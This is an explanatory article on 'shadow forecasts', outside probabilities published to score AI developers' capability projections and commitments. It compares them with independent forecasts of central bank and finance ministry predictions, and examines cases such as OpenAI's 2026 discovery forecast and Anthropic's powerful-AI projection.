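# Independent shadow forecasts as a check on AI developers' own projections

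## What AI developers predict and promise, and what a shadow forecast is

In artificial intelligence (AI), a shadow forecast is an outsider's published probability for an event that an AI developer has projected, aimed at or promised. Once the outcome is known, the outsider and the developer are scored by the same rule. AI developers here are the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). They publish dates for future capabilities, targets for safety work and promises about their own conduct, and they usually grade the results themselves. Economists have long published rival forecasts next to those of central banks and finance ministries. Nobody appears to run a full scheme like this for AI developers, so the evidence for the idea comes from the economic precedents and a few partial attempts in AI.

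### Projections, goals and commitments

A projection is a developer's statement of what it expects to happen and by when. Anthropic, for instance, considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anyone can check a projection by comparing it with events once the date arrives. Even a sincere projection can be wrong about timing or scale, in either direction.

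A goal is something a developer says it aims to achieve by a date, without binding itself to do so. For example, Anthropic aims to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Goals are checked by assessing whether the company did the work on time and to the standard it first described. Missing a goal doesn't necessarily mean the company forecast badly. Anthropic publishes its goals partly as a "forcing function", a public deadline that pushes many departments to coordinate, and a company may well set such a deadline while privately believing it has only an even chance of meeting it.

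A commitment is a developer's promise to do or not do something. In *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, OpenAI promises to respond, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This promise has no date and depends on a condition, so checking it requires continuous monitoring. OpenAI also decides what counts as unacceptable. A year without incident might mean that OpenAI kept its promise or only that the condition never arose.

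It also takes a saved copy of the original words, because a company can rewrite a commitment as well as break it. In July 2026 Anthropic reworded its undertaking to keep the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, up to date. The 90-day clock used to start with an internal update to the document. It now starts when the company deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic logged the change openly and described it as a clarification. Still, someone who read only the current wording could never catch a breach of the old one. (Anthropic had phrased the undertaking as a plan, which puts it somewhere between a goal and a commitment. Real statements often sit awkwardly like this.)

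### Why the statements matter

Developers also give these forecasts to governments as advice. Anthropic included its expectation of very powerful AI by about early 2027 in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House on national AI policy, as Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has pointed out. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) also combines forecasts with policy requests. OpenAI wrote that AI at roughly the present level of capability should mostly face minimal additional regulation, and certainly not a patchwork of 50 different state regimes. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived at a speed society has never seen, OpenAI expected typical regulation to be of little use, and thought developers would probably have to work closely with the governments of several countries. Which of these policies makes sense depends on how fast AI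 improves, so a reader who accepts the forecast has accepted a good part of the policy argument.

AI developers do not always ask for lighter regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's account of how AI is speeding up its research appeared at the same time as an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the essay, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

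A company that expects to build something extraordinary within two years will also find it easier to raise money and hire researchers than one that expects slow progress. The sums are large. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes Anthropic's initial public offering as the biggest in history, though only in passing and in an opinion newsletter.

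Developers sometimes exaggerate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI executives had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5, one of the company's earlier models, had solved open mathematical problems. But a developer can also gain from understatement, which may calm regulators and the public, or set a target that the company later beats easily. An outsider who discounted everything developers said would have done badly in 2026.

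### What OpenAI expected of 2026

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of making "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that it would have systems that could make "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond", but added that it could be wrong.

By May that description no longer fit the results. OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that falls towards 1 as n increases. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that n to the power 1.014 is achievable. Outside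 mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI called it the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics.

In September, AI agents solved a much bigger problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, since a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that use tools and exchange messages), and it produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* lists the problem as one of six that were still open from the seven that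 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an outside review of the release, reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. By the time of the review, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), a computer scientist's view of the release, ranks 6 October among the biggest days in mathematical history.

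Two more announcements followed before the end of November. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem related to the spacing of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

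On any ordinary reading, OpenAI's forecast was far too cautious. The company placed the more significant discoveries in 2028 or later, but they came in 2026, some of them from its own models. Yet its statement about 2026 is not strictly false, because it set a minimum and no maximum, and a system that can settle a Millennium Prize problem can surely make very small discoveries too. Its confidence about 2028 also does not rule out an earlier arrival. OpenAI gave no probability for either statement and did not define "small" or "significant". It also wrote of discoveries in general, whereas the most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can often check the answer. The wording is loose enough that readers can call the forecast either a bad miss or fulfilled.

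The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's caution was deliberate. The company started training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof only on 28 August 2026 and described a step change in its performance, which looks like honest surprise. But when it announced the Erdős result in May, it called the progress "not unexpected", only six months after it had written of very small discoveries. Forecasts also varied within the company. Kevin Weil, the head of its science team, made a bolder one, reported by The Decoder, that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. A company with several loosely worded forecasts can later point to the one that came closest.

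Outsiders may not have predicted 2026 any better. The same article reports the mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI could then solve only one to two per cent of open problems with minimal human help. By October, OpenAI's model had produced full or partial results on about nine per cent of the problems it attempted. Tao was describing what AI could do at the time and had a different pool of problems in mind, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how modest the starting point looked.

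### What a shadow forecast adds

A shadow forecast adds a dated rival probability to a developer's own projections, fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose that in November 2025 an outside group had published a 3% probability that an AI system would produce a proof settling one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems by 31 December 2026. That forecast would have been badly wrong, but anyone could have seen exactly how wrong and compared it with OpenAI's own number, if OpenAI had given one.

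A shadow forecast is made before the outcome is known, unlike a fact-check, which begins after the event. A fact-checker can establish that a developer missed a date, but hindsight makes the miss look obvious, and the checker never had to make a numerical prediction. Safety auditors examine a company's present controls, often with access to confidential material, and may find that its monitoring is weak without estimating whether the company will fix it by July.

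People with opinions about AI timelines do make predictions, but they tend to choose their own milestones and vague dates. A developer who expects one thing by 2027 and a critic who expects another "within a decade or two" may therefore not disagree about anything specific. Redwood Research came much closer to a shadow forecast in a late 2025 essay on Anthropic's early 2027 projection. It specified what the AI would have to be able to do and put the probability at around 6%. Anthropic had not given a probability, so Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic's was about 50%.

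### Probabilities and calibration

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance also gives it a 20% chance of not happening, so a single outcome is little evidence of whether 80% was a good estimate. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each and eight happen, the forecaster looks well calibrated. If only four happen, the forecaster was probably overconfident, and if all ten happen, possibly underconfident.

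Ten events is a small sample, however. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly eight of them happen only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about one time in eight, by bad luck alone. Redwood Research made the same allowance for Anthropic, because a calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of failing and one failure should not count for too much. The same caution applies to outsiders' forecasts. If powerful AI has not arrived by early 2027, the 6% forecast will look good, but that one success would not show that Redwood Research generally forecasts better than Anthropic. Showing that would require both to give probabilities on many questions.

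### The central bank model

People can already compare central banks' economic forecasts with independent ones. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to work through the economy, so a central bank has to estimate where inflation and growth are heading when it sets rates. It publishes these projections several times a year, and analysts at commercial banks and research institutes publish their own for the same quantities and years. A statistics office, usually separate from the central bank, later publishes the actual figures, and anyone can check whose forecast was closer.

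Inflation forecasts are easy to check for two reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. First, inflation has a public definition, down to the basket of goods whose prices statisticians collect, while no office defines a "significant discovery". Second, the body that measures inflation is not the one that made the forecast. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on its own measurements when it announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern.

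## What outside forecasts have done for central banks and finance ministries

The simplest outside check on a central bank is a regular survey of people who forecast for a living. In the United States, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected inflation predictions since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a branch of the central bank itself, runs the survey every quarter and collects forecasts for up to four quarters ahead. Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a commercial publication, surveys about 50 banks, companies and consultancies at the start of each month and reports their consensus forecast.

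The UK Treasury publishes outside forecasts every month. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes a panel of about 30 forecasters, from both inside and outside London's financial firms, who give figures for the current year and the next. The Bank of England runs its own survey of outside forecasters and publishes the results alongside its quarterly forecast, so readers can compare the two on the day they appear.

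### Shadow committees

A shadow committee parallels the central bank's decision-making rather than its forecasting. The Shadow Open Market Committee, founded in 1973 by the economists Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer, is named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members meet about twice a year and publish papers and statements on what the official committee is getting wrong.

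New Zealand and Australia have shadow boards whose members answer in percentages. Before each interest rate decision by New Zealand's central bank, the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research asks a panel of economists and business people to spread 100 percentage points across the possible rates. It publishes each member's answer and the average. The Australian National University runs a similar board that shadows the Reserve Bank of Australia and also asks members about the right interest rate six and twelve months ahead.

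These percentages express how confident each member is that a decision would be right, not how likely the central bank is to make it. A member who puts 70% on a cut may well expect the bank to do something else. Later events can't show whether 70% was a good number, so nobody can score it. An outside panel that voted on whether an AI developer should release a model could offer a useful second opinion, but for the same reason it would never build up a track record.

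### Who forecasts better

Most research on accuracy concerns the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Its staff write a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, and the Fed keeps that forecast secret for five years. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) found that the staff knew considerably more about future inflation than commercial forecasters did. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023), a survey of this research, reports that the staff's average squared error was about 25% lower than the commercial forecasters' at most forecast horizons.

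The working paper behind that article, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996), compares staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with forecasts from three commercial sources, including Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When the two disagreed, inflation on average came out close to the staff forecast. If the commercial forecasters expected 4% and the staff expected 5%, for example, the average outcome was around 5%, so anyone who had both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one. The result held when Romer and Romer left out the early 1980s, when the staff had correctly foreseen a sharp fall in inflation. It also held when they put the staff at a disadvantage by using its forecast from the month before.

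Economists call this extra accuracy an information advantage. Romer and Romer thought the Fed's staff were probably better at interpreting information, since the Fed spends far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial firm. They doubted that the advantage came from seeing official statistics early, because the Fed gets the inflation and unemployment figures at most a few days before the public. They also doubted that it came from inside knowledge of future interest rates.

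Later research gives more weight to inside knowledge. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2025) attributes roughly a quarter of the gap in squared errors to the Fed's knowledge of its own future policy. An AI developer has the same kind of advantage, and probably a larger one, because it decides when to train and release the models it makes projections about.

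The Fed's advantage did not last. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) found that between 1992 and 2001 the advantage held only for inflation and only over very short horizons. *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* (Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2019) compared staff forecasts with Blue Chip's from 1984 to 2015, using a rolling window of 60 meetings. The staff's short-range advantage in forecasting inflation and growth faded in the early 2000s. It persisted only for current-quarter estimates of unemployment and interest rates.

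Some of the change may reflect a calmer economy, which was easier for everyone to forecast. But Hoesch and colleagues also point to the Fed's growing openness. The Fed began publishing minutes in 1993, issued a statement after every meeting from 1999, and in August 2003 started to indicate how long it expected its policy to last. Several of the shifts they detect fall close to these dates, though the timing alone doesn't show that openness caused them. Not every study agrees that the advantage has gone. Binder and Sekkel cite Paul (2019), who used data up to 2013 and found the staff still ahead at longer horizons.

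If openness did erode the Fed's advantage, outsiders forecasting AI today are probably more like commercial forecasters in the 1970s than those in the 2010s, since developers keep many of their results private. But Romer and Romer studied forecasts that the staff wrote for their own bosses. Investors and governments also read a developer's public projection, and it may contain much less of what the company knows. An outsider could therefore beat the published projection and still do worse than the company's private one.

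The best recent British evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). It compares the Bank's typical error with that of the average outside forecast one, two and three years ahead, using forecasts made between 2015 and 2025. For economic growth, the two errors were the same. For inflation, the outside error was about 10% larger one year ahead and the same after that, and for unemployment it was 10% to 20% larger. Matching the average is quite a good result, because individual errors partly cancel out in it and few forecasters beat it consistently.

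The Bank's own staff did this evaluation, but they published the data and code, so anyone can repeat it. Coroneo, an academic at the University of York, had already reached much the same conclusion about inflation by comparing the Bank's forecasts with those of the Treasury's panel from 2004 to 2023. Coroneo found no reliable difference between them at any horizon, except that the Bank did better four quarters ahead under a scoring rule that counts overestimates more heavily than underestimates.

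Coroneo's study also shows that a large archive can contain few comparable forecasts. The Treasury's panel predicts inflation for the last quarter of a calendar year, while the Bank predicts a fixed number of quarters ahead. At each horizon, the two match only once a year, so two decades of monthly surveys gave Coroneo 20 comparisons.

### When outsiders make the same mistake

A central bank can match outside forecasters' accuracy even when all of them are badly wrong. The Bank of England's typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points before the Covid-19 pandemic and 3.7 points from 2022 to 2025. Outside forecasters also became less accurate, which is why the Bank still compares respectably with them over the whole decade.

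The errors mostly went in one direction. In forecasts made from August 2021 on, the Bank underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly 3. It kept making these errors after inflation peaked in late 2022, when fast-rising prices could no longer have been a surprise.

Forecasters in the United States did no better. According to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025), households, professional forecasters and Fed policymakers all made large errors between 2020 and 2024. Binder and Sekkel show that the policymakers and respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters underpredicted inflation as it rose during 2021 because they expected the pressure on prices to pass quickly.

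Outsiders share official errors partly because they work from the same evidence. In mid-2021, no forecaster had data reflecting Russia's later invasion of Ukraine. Coroneo adds that the Bank and the outside forecasters may both have relied on financial markets' mistaken expectations of interest rates. Some outsiders may also lean on the official forecast. Even a simple statistical model that only extrapolates past inflation underpredicted inflation two and three years ahead by about as much as the Bank did.

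A rival forecast is therefore unlikely to warn of an error that everybody is making. It is mainly useful afterwards, for judging an institution's claim that it was unlucky. That claim looks weaker if informed outsiders did clearly better with the same public information, and stronger if they did equally badly, though that still doesn't prove that nobody could have done better. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank was slow to react as well as unlucky. Its short-range errors were growing and repeatedly in the same direction, and a method that treated this pattern as a change of trend would have produced substantially better forecasts. They already knew the outcome when they tested the method, which made the task easier than it was in 2021.

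Outside forecasters also can't check projections of variables they aren't asked to forecast. The Bank's wage growth forecasts were among its worst, but the survey of outside forecasters it used covers only inflation, growth and unemployment, so the Bank could compare its wage forecasts with statistical models but not with outside forecasts.

### Why the 2022 forecast was wrong

A central bank bases its forecast on conditioning assumptions, which are things the forecast takes as given. The Bank of England, for example, takes the future paths of interest rates and wholesale energy prices from financial markets, and assumes that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans. When a forecast is wrong, the Bank can ask how much of the error came from these assumptions and how much from its own understanding of the economy.

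In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back towards its 2% target. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the Bank's forecast of about 2.6% for that quarter.

To find out how much of this came from energy, the Bank's staff took the August 2021 forecast, replaced the assumed energy prices with the actual ones, and ran it through an economic model again. The rerun raised the forecast for late 2022 by about 4 points, to roughly 6.6%. The error then splits into two parts:

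(10.8 − 6.6) + (6.6 − 2.6) = 4.2 + 4.0 = 8.2 percentage points.

Wrong energy assumptions account for the 4.0, and everything else accounts for the 4.2. Wholesale gas prices had risen by more than 600%, and by the third quarter of 2022 the Bank's assumed path was 77% too low.

Most of the remainder came from the prices that Britain's trading partners charged for their exports. The Bank could explain almost 1 more point using its normal estimate of how strongly these prices feed through to British shoppers. Staff attributed a further 2 points to the higher prices feeding through faster and more fully than normal. The Bank also raised interest rates by 5.15 points, when markets had expected 0.45, and without that increase inflation would presumably have been higher still.

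The Bank itself decided how to divide its error, and the split is less clear-cut than it looks from the figures. Staff estimated the extra 2 points by judgement after studying which prices had risen, and those points could equally be called a fault in the Bank's model, which had assumed too slow a response. The rerun for energy also used a newer model that treats energy prices better, so it includes some of what the Bank has learned since 2021.

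In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, defends the Bank on this point. Taylor argues that the Bank would have predicted much of the rise in inflation if it had known energy prices in advance, and that judging its forecasts without allowing for this is like a professor grading "this week's homework using last week's answer key". The comparison is fair for the invasion of Ukraine, which the Bank could hardly have foreseen, but less so for the Bank's own assumptions about energy prices. In August 2022 it assumed that prices would stay near their peak, although it also examined a scenario in which they fell as markets expected. In November it switched to the markets' expectations, but prices then fell even faster, and the long recession it had forecast that autumn did not happen.

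Wrong assumptions explain very little of what happened next. Energy prices fell further than the Bank of England had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast, but inflation was higher. The Bank attributes much of this to workers winning higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raising prices again. The Bank seems to have misjudged how the economy works, which is a more useful finding than a wrong assumption because the Bank can do something about it.

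The same method could show whether an AI developer's projection failed through bad luck or bad judgement. Suppose a developer projected that it would have an automated researcher by 2028, assuming a certain amount of computing power. If it got the computing power but still missed the date, it could not blame a shortage of chips. This only works if the developer wrote the assumption down beforehand. An AI projection is also harder to rerun, because no developer has published a model that predicts dates from computing power as explicitly as the Bank's models predict inflation from gas prices.

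### Whether scrutiny changed the Bank

The Bank of England has had two major outside reviews of its forecasting since the 2008 financial crisis. In 2012 David Stockton, a former head of research at the Fed, reviewed the Bank's record during and after the crisis for its governing body. As Binder and Sekkel recount, Stockton found that the Bank's forecasting performance had become worse and was "marginally worse than that of outside forecasters". The second finding matters because the Bank could otherwise have blamed its errors on the crisis, which the outside forecasters had also faced.

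Stockton, a well-informed critic, blamed inertia in 2012. Each forecast began as an update of the previous one, and the Bank had few ways to prompt a fundamental rethink. In 2026 Taylor, an insider, was still describing nearly the same practice. The Bank had built each forecast by adding the latest news to the last one, so old distortions could accumulate. The Bank's staff are now rebuilding its models from first principles, which Taylor welcomes.

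In 2015 the Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office, an internal unit, found that the Bank's unemployment forecasts had been persistently too high. According to the Bank's 2026 evaluation, they remained too high on average over the following decade.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, led the second review, which appeared in 2024 after the inflation surge. He found that the Bank's forecast errors were barely distinguishable from those of outside forecasters and, as Coroneo reports, thought unusually large errors had probably been inevitable in the circumstances. He still criticised how the Bank worked, and recommended that staff regularly analyse their forecast errors and record in detail when they had overruled their models. He also wanted the Bank to put less weight on its single central forecast and more on alternative scenarios, and to drop its fan charts, which showed a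 range of possible outcomes around the central forecast.

The Bank has acted on much of this. Its 2026 evaluation is a response to Bernanke, and it plans further evaluations. It has improved how its main model handles energy, changed its estimate of how quickly interest rates affect the economy, and now reviews the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. It has also changed the published forecast from the policy committee's best collective judgement to a staff proposal that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline.

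The Bank still usually bases its forecast on interest rates implied by financial markets, which Taylor and Coroneo both consider poor predictors. Taylor partly blames this practice for a new run of one-sided errors from February 2025 to February 2026, this time with inflation lower than forecast. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, report that outside economists discussed at length questions Bernanke had not addressed, including whether the Bank should publish the interest rates it prefers or hand the forecast to its staff.

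The Bank became harder to check in April 2026, when it published three scenarios and no central forecast during a new energy shock. According to Taylor, none was the staff's or the committee's best guess, and market prices implied only about a 5% chance of energy prices exceeding those in the most extreme scenario. The Bank had omitted a central forecast only once before in recent years, in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Without a best guess or a probability for each scenario, outsiders can't judge afterwards how well the Bank predicted inflation. Taylor reconstructed a central path, which lay between the two milder scenarios, and suggested that the Bank could give the public some guidance on probabilities in future.

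Scenarios may well be the more honest way to describe a very uncertain situation. But AI developers could also turn to them, and a company criticised for missing a date might publish only a range of possible futures.

It is hard to say how much credit rival forecasts deserve for any of these reforms. Both reviews followed large public failures, and Bernanke recommended major changes even though outside forecasters had done no better. The rival forecasts did give both reviewers a standard for judging the official ones. It is too early to tell whether the recent reforms have made the Bank's forecasts more accurate.

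### Finance ministries and optimistic budgets

Finance ministries have a stronger motive than central banks to bias their forecasts. A government that predicts high growth can also predict high tax revenue, and then promise new spending without admitting to a larger deficit. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms.

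The optimistic bias was also larger in euro-area countries, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income. Their governments could comply on paper by forecasting an improvement, without cutting anything. Chile asks independent panels of experts to estimate its trend growth and the long-run price of copper, its main export, and the government has to use their figures in its budget. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms.

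Outside forecasts of growth and budgets, unlike those of inflation, added useful information in advance. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that private forecasters were generally less optimistic than governments about both. When a government was especially optimistic compared with private forecasters, it was more likely to turn out wrong. A reader could therefore have treated a large gap between the two forecasts as a warning.

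Many countries have set up independent fiscal bodies, with different powers. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecast instead of ministers since 2010, while others only assess or endorse the government's own figures. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with such bodies tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, but described the evidence as tentative. It is unclear whether the bodies caused the difference, because governments that already forecast honestly may be more willing to set one up.

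Independent forecasts can still be too optimistic. The Office for Budget Responsibility has to assume that the government will do what it has announced. The Bank of England notes that public borrowing has generally turned out higher than expected in recent years. An outside forecaster who had to take an AI developer's stated plans as given would risk the same error.

AI developers resemble finance ministries more than central banks because they can gain money and influence from what they predict. It is therefore encouraging that private forecasters did not fully share the governments' optimism. But Chile and the UK went beyond publishing rival forecasts and had independent bodies produce the official forecast, or the parts of it that the government was most tempted to skew. The evidence for this approach is better than the evidence that a government will change its forecast because an outsider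 has published a different one.

### Where the analogy fails

Economists can check their forecasts against figures from an independent statistics office, which AI forecasters lack, but even those figures can change. Britain's statisticians never revise consumer price inflation after its first publication, but they do revise growth and wages, sometimes years later. The Bank of England's typical error since August 2021 for growth in the current year was 0.5 percentage points measured against the first figures, but 1.4 points when the same forecasts were measured against revised figures. In AI, disputes about what happened are likely to be more frequent and harder to settle.

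Economic forecasts are also repeated. The Bank forecasts the same few quantities every quarter, so it builds up a record of its errors. Even so, when it checked its forecasts since August 2021 for bias, it had 13 errors to study at one year ahead and only five at three years. Many of the most important AI projections concern one-time events, such as the first fully automated research team. An outside group could wait years for the next comparable case, and by then the developer might be using different models, methods and definitions.

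Central banks also have a legal target. The Bank of England must aim for 2% inflation, and if inflation is more than a percentage point above or below that, its governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Parliament and the public therefore know what the Bank is trying to achieve and when it owes them an explanation. An AI developer mostly chooses its own goals and can drop or replace them.

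The target makes inflation easier to predict as well. When inflation drifts away from 2%, the Bank changes interest rates to bring it back, so in calm times a forecaster who predicts 2% three years ahead will usually be close. Between 2015 and 2019, the Bank's typical error was 0.5 percentage points three years ahead, slightly smaller than its error at one year. AI capabilities, by contrast, have no normal level to return to, so if progress is a little faster than a forecaster expected, the error is likely to grow each year.

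## Turning a developer's statement into a question that can be settled

There is no official index for AI developers' projections, as there is for inflation, so an outside forecaster has to write the question first. The forecaster chooses which of the developer's statements to test, saves a dated copy of it (its vintage), defines the event and sets the date. The forecaster then works out what probability the developer meant, names the evidence that will settle the question, records the developer's assumptions, and asks the developer to correct any misreading.

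Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did most of this in a November 2025 essay, which gave Anthropic's projection of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a 6% chance of being right. As far as Redwood Research knew, no other AI company had an official date of this kind. Greenblatt explains most of his choices, including those he was unsure about, so readers can see where someone else might have chosen differently.

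### Choosing and saving the statement

Anthropic's projection has appeared in three versions that differ in strength. In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. In its policy filing to the White House, dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic made the strongest claim in the blog post announcing the filing, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this view to Amodei's essay, which was less definite.

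A policy filing has a date and a recipient, officials may act on it, and the company can't quietly edit it after sending it. A blog post also states the company's position and reaches more people, but its writer may simplify, and the company can change it at any time. Executives are often less guarded in interviews, and the interviewer can ask for a number, but one executive's view is weaker evidence of what the company as a whole expects. Greenblatt, for example, knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Jack Clark, one of its founders, who expected powerful AI so soon.

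The filing seems the best text to test when a company offers a forecast to governments as advice. Greenblatt instead took the date mostly from the blog post and the definition from Amodei's essay. He had a reason to combine them, since the post refers to the essay. But none of the three documents contains both the firmest date and the most demanding definition, so Anthropic could fairly object that it never made that exact projection.

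Writing a separate question for each statement would avoid the problem. The date is easiest to settle for another sentence in the filing: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." It uses "will" rather than "could", and the administration's term ends on 20 January 2029.

Saving the original text matters even when nobody edits it, because its author may later describe it differently. Anthropic's blog post still had its original wording on 28 November 2026. But in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled writing in his own essay that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". The essay is much more cautious, so a question writer who relied on his summary would have tested a bolder forecast than the one he published.

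### Defining the event

Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. Such a system could work on its own for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

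Nobody can measure whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel laureate, so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over. He inferred that powerful AI could:

- do all or virtually all of the research and development (R&D) behind AI itself, at least as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the scientific R&D that people could do remotely, in most fields, at any one company;
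- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

These inferences depend on the millions of fast copies, which Anthropic left out of the shorter definition in its filing. Greenblatt also considered a milder reading, that Amodei might have meant each copy would match one brilliant person, while a large company also needs people who think differently from each other. AI could then fill any single job but couldn't replace a whole research department without a lot of human help. Greenblatt rejected this reading because it fits badly with the phrase "country of geniuses", which the filing does include.

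He would call the projection clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could do none of the three things, but he doesn't say what would make it true. If AI could run AI research but not most office work, the projection would be neither clearly false nor clearly fulfilled. Partial success of this kind is quite likely. Amodei's essay gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do. AI systems did that repeatedly in 2026, but a system can prove theorems without being able to run a company's research.

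Amodei told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. He may be right about a clear success, but the question's wording matters more for a near miss, when the developer and its critics will each have a reading that suits them.

One way round the problem is to define the event by a company's choice. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This avoids counting lines of code or hours saved. But no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody would have to guess what it would do.

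### Ninety per cent of whose code?

A statement that gives a percentage is still imprecise if the reader can't tell what it is a percentage of. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months.

About six months after making the forecast, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and about 50% across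 the company.

The original sentence names no company, so many listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. On that reading the forecast was wrong. If Greenblatt's estimate is roughly right, it was also wrong for merged code across Anthropic, though it was true of some teams.

The kind of code counted also matters. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines in a month, half of them written by AI, and its staff also use AI to write 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI wrote 50% of the merged code but (50,000 + 400,000) ÷ 500,000 = 90% of all the code. Both figures are accurate, so the company can choose between them after the deadline.

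One question that could be settled is "Between 1 and 30 September 2025, did AI models generate at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its main code repositories, by the company's published count?" It would also need a rule for counting lines that a person edited after AI wrote them.

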